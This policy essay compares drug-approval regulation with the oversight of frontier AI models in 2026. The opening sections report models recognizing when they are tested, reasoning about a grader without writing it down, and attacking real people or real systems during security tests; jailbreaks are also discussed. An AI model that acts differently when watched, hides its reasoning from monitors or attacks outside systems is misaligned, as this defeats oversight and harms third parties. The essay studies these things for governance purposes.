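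Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and found signs that the model considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of sessions from the company's main set of behaviour tests. The company thought this rate was low enough for the tests, together with its other evidence, to remain informative.

If 10,000 test transcripts contain no serious misbehaviour, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 1 in 3,300. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the 7,100 transcripts in which it didn't suspect one count, but the limit rises only to about 1 in 2,400. This second limit holds only if the model is no better at recognizing tests in the situations where it would misbehave. An invented chance to steal secrets may look much more artificial than a request to fix a bug. If the model recognizes every such trap, the clean result is no evidence of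 how it would act on a real opportunity.

Later models appear to react to tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, a reviewing model linked signs of test recognition to a choice that Mythos 5.2 made, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The 29 percent figure for Mythos Preview measures something different, so it isn't comparable. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because the size of the change matters more than how often the model notices a test. Anthropic can study this by suppressing the internal signs of recognition and running a test again.

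Companies could rely less on tests if they could watch models closely in use. To do this, they typically have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In earlier work on its tests for sabotage, the institute also said that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which limits its evaluations. During Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic found a few episodes that a monitor reading only the text would have missed. Internal signs suggested the model was working out how a grader would score it, but its written reasoning did not mention this.

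Models can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. In July 2026, during a security test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model treats the test as unreal in its reasoning.

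### Fast failures and slow ones

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A company that tests 20,000 conversations before release has an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one such answer. If the public then has ten million conversations a day with the model, it will give about 100 dangerous answers on the first day. No drug company gets evidence that quickly, and this speed is one reason OpenAI needed only a weekend to recognize its mistake.

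Having more users doesn't make slow harms appear sooner, such as a dependence on chatbots that takes three months of daily use to develop. People also change how they use chatbots, so a test designed around earlier habits can miss harms that come from new ones. OpenAI said in 2025 that many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

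The rule of three assumes that the rate of harm stays the same, but attackers can raise that rate for an AI model. One person can find a way around the model's safety rules, known as a jailbreak, and share it with everyone. Drugs don't start causing more liver damage in this way. Testers at the AI Security Institute generally needed several hours to find a working jailbreak, up from minutes for the previous generation of models, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. A first month without harm may only mean that nobody has yet found or shared a good method.

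Even a clear failure can go unnoticed if nobody looks for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three of the incidents in July 2026. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only after discovering in August that the search had missed some records.

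Even so, the company was then able to search about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work, and it found no further cases as serious. The FDA could not do anything similar for hydroxychloroquine in 2020, when it did not know how many patients had taken the drug. Complete records are an advantage for AI developers, although they don't include what a user did after closing the chat.

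### Withdrawing a model

Most people use models that run on the company's own computers. The company can cut off access to these models within minutes if it is willing to leave users without a replacement. Replacing one safely takes longer, as OpenAI found, but a day is far shorter than the 30-month dispute over Makena. Withdrawal reaches every user at once, but so does a bad update, which is why a staged release should begin with a small share of users.

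Some companies publish a model's weights for anyone to download. They can't take those copies back or make anyone install a correction, and the download doesn't include the filters that a company runs around its hosted models. Publishing weights is therefore more like giving a one-time gene therapy than selling a pill. Henry and colleagues' argument for releasing early and learning afterwards depends on being able to withdraw the product, so it supports early release of a hosted model much better than early publication of weights. If thieves copy a hosted model's weights, the company can't withdraw those copies either.

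Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done. If the model has published a working method of attack, the method stays on the internet after the model is switched off.

### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

AI models change much faster than pills, which have the same ingredients years after their trials. In May 2026, a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version with the same name. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed one simulated cyberattack in six of ten attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had passed it before, including the earlier Mythos version (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*). Test results from April would therefore have understated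 what the product could do in May.

Carpenter and Ezell think FDA-style approval depends on certain conditions, including a stable product. They describe where drugs meet these conditions and where frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) may not.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule that thousands of patients take in the same form | Developers and customers can retrain a model or attach new tools to it |
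| Known companies | A sponsor answers for each drug | The company that offers a model to users may not be the one that built it |
| Measurable risks | Doctors know many likely harms, such as liver damage, and can count them | Many harms have no known probability, and nobody has thought of some of them |
| Visible testing | The regulator knows about the trials and sees the results | Companies share incomplete and inconsistent information |
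| Visible development and sale | Insurers and licensed doctors make secret sales difficult | Small or foreign laboratories might build models unseen |

Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and measuring catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles, with measurement perhaps the more important. Evaluators often look for dangers through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but testers mostly try what they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

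Outside scrutiny of AI companies has increased since 2024, but it still depends heavily on their consent. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a review by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, whereas a drug company has no such right over the FDA's findings. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews. In banking, by comparison, US government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners.

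The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an FDA-like regime to Congress in 2023 for AI systems about to go into wide use. Other proposals would require licences for training large models or running big data centres. Licensing would partly solve the problem of the changing product, because the regulator would control training and computing equipment as well as each finished model. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the firms supplying it could notice an undeclared attempt. The high cost also limits the number of companies to watch, though cheaper training methods could weaken both advantages.

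Carpenter and Ezell themselves reply to several of the objections, and say that their list does not show approval regulation to be impossible. The FDA did not start with these conditions in place. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962, while doctors and statisticians were still working out how to run good trials. Lighter rules for AI, such as a duty to register models and report test results, could similarly prepare the way for approval regulation.

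European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation but moved towards the American standard, so strict rules in one country do not always drive business and regulators towards laxer ones. Drug regulation is itself far from perfectly enforced. For drugs the FDA approved in 2008, companies had promised to run 85 studies after approval, and five years later they had completed 26.

Gradual learning has a weakness if the first serious failure could be catastrophic, so some supporters of licensing want strict rules from the beginning. That is a good reason not to wait for a disaster, but regulators would still have to decide which test results should lead to a refusal. Their arguments are more convincing on enforcement than on measurement, because governments can find large data centres, but evaluators still have no test for catastrophic risk as dependable as a blood test for liver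 damage.

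## How competition shortens the observation of AI models, and what could protect it

In the spring of 2026 the US government nearly asked AI companies for up to three months of access to their most capable models before release. It asked for up to one month instead, and companies could still decline. Competition, especially with China, was the main reason for the shorter period.

### From 90 days to 30

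The idea began as a comparison with medicine. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which new models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier, and officials were worried about attacks on business and government networks. The White House chief of staff soon publicly rebuked Hassett, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

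The draft order was milder than Hassett's remark. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that it would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

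Since the previous evening, Trump had spoken with David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, all opponents or sceptics of the order, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Sacks, an investor, had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Musk and Zuckerberg run xAI and Meta, whose models compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

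Drug companies, which needed their customers' trust, backed the FDA's two-month rule for Covid vaccines in 2020. But if an AI model is unusually good at breaking into computers, most of the people it could hurt are not customers of the company that sells it, so the company has less to gain from publicly delaying its release.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites companies to give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to "other trusted partners". The public might wait longer than these partners. But the order sets no minimum, and it covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a classified test. It also explicitly does not authorize a mandatory licence.

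PBS suggested that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. Sacks called the shorter one "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. If he is right, the order lets the government examine each model but adds no time to observe it. In the reported objections to 90 days, no one argued that reviewers could find the same problems in 30.

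### Restrictions without published rules

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It said Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people.

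Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. According to the statement, the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor software flaws, all already known, that other public models could also find. Testers including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and none had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, and outsiders can't check its account against the government's because the government didn't publish one.

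Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the model came back with tighter limits and that more requests went to weaker models.

OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, with the government for about a month and planned to release it to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners instead. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The government cleared a broad release about twelve days later.

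Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary system was in practice a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. That is a reasonable inference from the timing. Axios' *AI+ Government* described "a shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

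Their most serious complaint is that nobody has stated the standard. Cato objects to FDA-style approval of AI in general, but considers the improvised version worse, because the FDA at least has to follow an established process and decide on technical grounds. The drug record supports this. Even for hydroxychloroquine, the FDA published its reasons for authorizing the drug and for later revoking the authorization. Nobody outside the process can say what the 19 days without Fable 5 were meant to establish, or whether they established it.

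At the start of August, the government finished the framework for carrying out the order but did not disclose the document, the tests or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had read it.

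Secret rules also make favouritism hard to detect. In May the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos Preview but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable in tests. There may have been a good reason. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow appeals to the courts. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law. A compulsory system would need a law anyway because, as Just Security points out, the order invokes no statute that would support one.

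### Shorter tests and slower studies

AI companies have also cut testing time without pressure from Washington. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but was giving some testers less than a week with a later model, o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automation speeds up existing tests, but it helps less with finding dangers that nobody has thought of.

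Testing an AI model in 2026 seems to take weeks. Anthropic describes weeks of outside testing for Fable 5, and OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6. These figures don't establish a trend, because the companies count different things.

Some safety policies have explicitly let AI companies relax their requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the decision. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause, on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. That reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave everyone worse off, because one careless developer allows all the others to relax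 their requirements, whereas a drug company must still run its trials if a rival skips one.

Rapid progress also makes slow studies less useful. METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the growth during an observation period of m months is:

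2^(m / 3.6)

| Observation period | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the signed order's maximum | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Six weeks, Mythos Preview inside Anthropic | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| Two months, median follow-up for Covid vaccines | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| 90 days, the draft order's maximum | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 3.2 years, median time to convert a drug's approval | 10.7 | About 1,600 times |

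If a study took as long as a typical confirmatory trial, its results would arrive years after users had abandoned the model. The last row shouldn't be read as a forecast, because METR's tasks are largely about software and the trend may not last three more years. A model that can complete longer tasks also isn't necessarily proportionally more dangerous.

The same arithmetic explains why companies hurry. Suppose two companies progress equally fast, but one holds every model back for 90 days. The model it offers will always handle tasks a little over half as long as those its rival's model can handle. With a 30-day wait, it will handle tasks 83 percent as long. If both companies wait the same length of time, neither falls behind.

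A slow study can still be useful if its question applies to more than one model. For instance, researchers could check whether models that flatter people in pre-release tests later make heavy users more isolated. The comparison would work like the trial-level test of a surrogate endpoint, with each model counting as one trial. AI companies release models often enough to supply the data points, which is an advantage over drug development.

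### Gan's racing model

The economist Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up development in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The calculation covers a future period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies gives a fixed share of its computing power to research that makes AI more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies choose. Gan also assumes that:

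- Danger rises with capability, and with how quickly capability is rising.
- Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger at every later stage.
- A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.
- One company wins a commercial prize. A head start of one year multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Each company then has to decide whether one more month of delay is worthwhile. Write V for the amount by which that month reduces the total danger, and r for the ordinary cost of waiting a month for one's profits, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. Companies bound by a common rule would accept the delay if V is at least r. A company that is racing accepts it only if:

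V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). The first term is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 percent, because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The second term is 7.5 percent, because arriving later lowers a company's chance of winning. Together they come to about 8.3 percent, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Each company acting alone would therefore refuse a month's delay that cut the danger by 2 percent, even though all three would accept it under a common rule.

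| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company holds back | 0.06%, rivals 35% | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one company has 27 percent of the effect it would have if it bound every company. Each company supplies a third of the danger, so removing one company's share would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 61 percent if the rivals carried on as before. They slow down somewhat, which lowers it to 57 percent. But if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the companies' value, a modest act of restraint would make the rivals speed up.

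The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chooses the value of κ that makes companies race at that speed. Halving κ lengthens the race to 29 months and lowers the risk to 49 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If that chance is below about 12 percent, the contest for the prize can no longer explain the assumed racing speed.

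Reaching 69 months would require the companies to nearly stop capability research for years, which no government has proposed. Halving the share of computing power that goes to research delays the end of the period by only about four months, because computing power keeps growing. The version with a 12-month limit is more realistic, and it achieves about two-fifths of the reduction in risk.

This argument depends on the assumption that time makes AI safer. If companies learned nothing about safety while they waited, delay would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow them down. The exact numbers deserve little weight. The more robust result is that a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have good reason to hurry.

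### Beginning the follow-up before release

Drug regulators learned to ask that a confirmatory trial already be running when a drug is approved, because patients have little reason to join one afterwards. The problem is worse for follow-up studies of an AI model, because once everyone can use the model, there is nobody left to compare its users with.

A randomized rollout would solve this. The company would choose by lottery which users get the new model first, and keep the rest on the old one for a few months. It would lose little, since most rollouts already begin with a small share of users. The waiting group would get the model later, much as participants on placebo would have got the Covid vaccine in a blinded crossover.

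Such a study could detect small increases in harm because chatbots have so many users. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people have a mental health crisis in any three months, and the new model raises this to 1.1 in 1,000. Researchers would need about 1.6 million people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No vaccine trial could recruit that many, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number in a day if enough of them agreed to follow-up.

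OpenAI's flattering update showed that a randomized comparison can mislead when its endpoint is poorly chosen. Researchers could ask people months later how they were sleeping, or whether they regretted acting on the model's advice, instead of measuring whether they like the model. Many wouldn't answer, and the chat records can't supply the missing information.

Some people in the waiting group would also switch to a rival's chatbot, as patients leave a placebo group when they can get the drug elsewhere. And the method can't detect harm to third parties. If attackers in the first group use the model to break into a hospital, patients suffer whichever group they are in. Companies need targeted testing and a restricted partner stage for such harm.

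### Expiry dates and withdrawal triggers

Accelerated approval continues until someone ends it, so delay favours the seller. Makena stayed on the market for four years after its confirmatory trial failed. Permission that expires would put the burden on the company instead. For example, a developer might be allowed to offer a model to 200 organizations for 60 days, and access would then end unless an outside evaluator had published the results.

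Expiry is useful only if regulators are willing to let permission expire. Emergency authorizations were also temporary, yet the last ones for Covid vaccines lasted more than four and a half years. Renewal could become a formality, particularly once hospitals or banks depend on a model. Evaluators would also face a deadline for every renewal, and FDA approvals bunched up just before reviewers' deadlines. If customers could return to the previous model when permission expires, refusing renewal would be less disruptive than the sudden shutdown of Fable 5, which left customers no time to prepare.

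A withdrawal trigger is a result that the company and the regulator agree in advance will end or narrow access. If Fable 5 had had one, the argument in June would have been about whether a particular jailbreak met the definition. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to recalling a model, and that perfect resistance is probably impossible at present. Officials may have disagreed for good reasons, but both sides would have been better off settling this before launch.

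Triggers need careful design because companies check so often. Suppose reviewers examine 100,000 sessions a day and will tolerate one forbidden action per 100,000. If two cases in a day trigger a withdrawal, a model that exactly meets the standard will fail on about a quarter of days. If the trigger is five cases, a false alarm will occur about once in nine months. A tenfold rise in the true rate will almost certainly set off that trigger on the first day, but a doubling will take 19 days on average. Clinical trials use a spending rule to handle repeated looks at the data, and AI companies could do the same.

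The best place to start is probably hacking. Whether a model can exploit a given flaw is a fairly objective question, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues, while tests for other harms are less developed. The article presents the order's classified test as a good basis for binding rules. But a trigger based on a secret threshold would help only the companies that know it, so the government would have to tell every affected developer what the threshold is, even if the test questions stay classified.

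Neither expiry nor triggers can recall published weights. A developer that intends to publish them needs to do all of its watching beforehand.

### Outside assessors and the September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he prefers for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

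- Monitoring of each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord followed several incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests. It creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

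The third layer could be the most useful. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An assessor who works inside a company, with the same access as its staff, might see such warnings in time to act, while one who receives only a finished report depends on what the company chose to include.

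The aducanumab case shows the value and the danger of working so closely with a company. FDA staff could analyse Biogen's results themselves, but the agency sidelined its own statisticians who had doubts. Embedded assessors could also come to side with the company, especially if they want to be asked back. They need raw records and the right to publish disagreements without the company's consent, and it would help if someone else paid them. As Gan notes, the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

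The accord also sets no minimum observation period and does not limit how fast companies develop models, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. Better safety work could still reduce the danger, but companies would use part of the improvement to go faster. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent, while the share for capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common rule, the same safety share lowers the chance to about 4 percent.

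Voluntary promises have sometimes held. In 2020, the main vaccine makers kept their pledge to wait for phase III results, but the FDA was already going to demand those results, so no company could gain by breaking the pledge. Drug companies had a much worse record of completing the studies they promised to run after approval, because breaking those promises had few consequences. Until someone enforces the accord, it looks more like those promises than the vaccine pledge.

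### A common waiting period

If a waiting period binds every developer, none falls behind its competitors by being careful. The two-month rule for Covid vaccines worked this way. Every maker faced the same wait and could plan its trial around it, and none gained by asking for a shorter one.

An AI company that holds a model back from release for 90 days can still train the next one and use the current one internally. The wait protects the public from problems that testing can reveal in that time, but it does nothing about dangers inside the company, where Mythos Preview's early versions behaved worst. Gan's common rule would slow the research itself, which addresses both kinds of danger but requires far more intrusive supervision.

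Outsiders can easily see when a company releases a model, but not what share of its computing power it devotes to research. A company that secretly exceeded the limit on that share would improve its chance of winning the prize. Rivals that agree to slow down may also break competition law. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish an agreement on research pace from one on prices, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

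Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every company to publish its capability discoveries immediately. No company could then gain a lead by rushing. This works only if the companies publish everything without delay, and foreign developers would get the findings too.

### Foreign rivals, delay and incumbents

The objection that limits on American companies help China stopped the May signing. After the GPT-5.6 restrictions, the risk consultancy RANE warned in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that they could slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win, both in developing models and in selling them abroad.

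The strength of this objection depends on the length of the wait and the size of the lead. In the spring Anthropic expected many rivals to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and a 30-day wait a twelfth to a sixth. The loss doesn't accumulate from one model to the next as long as development continues during the wait, but the loss from a limit on research does. The objection is therefore much stronger against Gan's common rule, and the calculations behind that rule leave out foreign competitors. It is also strong against unpredictable bans, because a foreign customer who lost Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to look for a supplier outside the United States.

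Delay also affects users. OpenAI complained that the restricted preview kept the best tools from people and businesses who could use them. But someone waiting for a new model usually still has the previous one and misses only the improvement between versions, whereas a patient waiting for the first effective drug may have nothing. For most uses, a few weeks without that improvement is a small loss, and it is justified if the time goes into tests that could change the release decision.

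The last objection is that review protects big companies from small ones. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed its framework only to selected firms and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Publication would remove the advantage of knowing the rules, but the cost of complying would still be harder to bear for a company with one product and little cash. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would spare most small developers. Sacks said this was the intention, with the order covering only models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". An open-source developer whose model crosses that line would still face a heavier burden, since it can't spread its testing over several stages of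 release.
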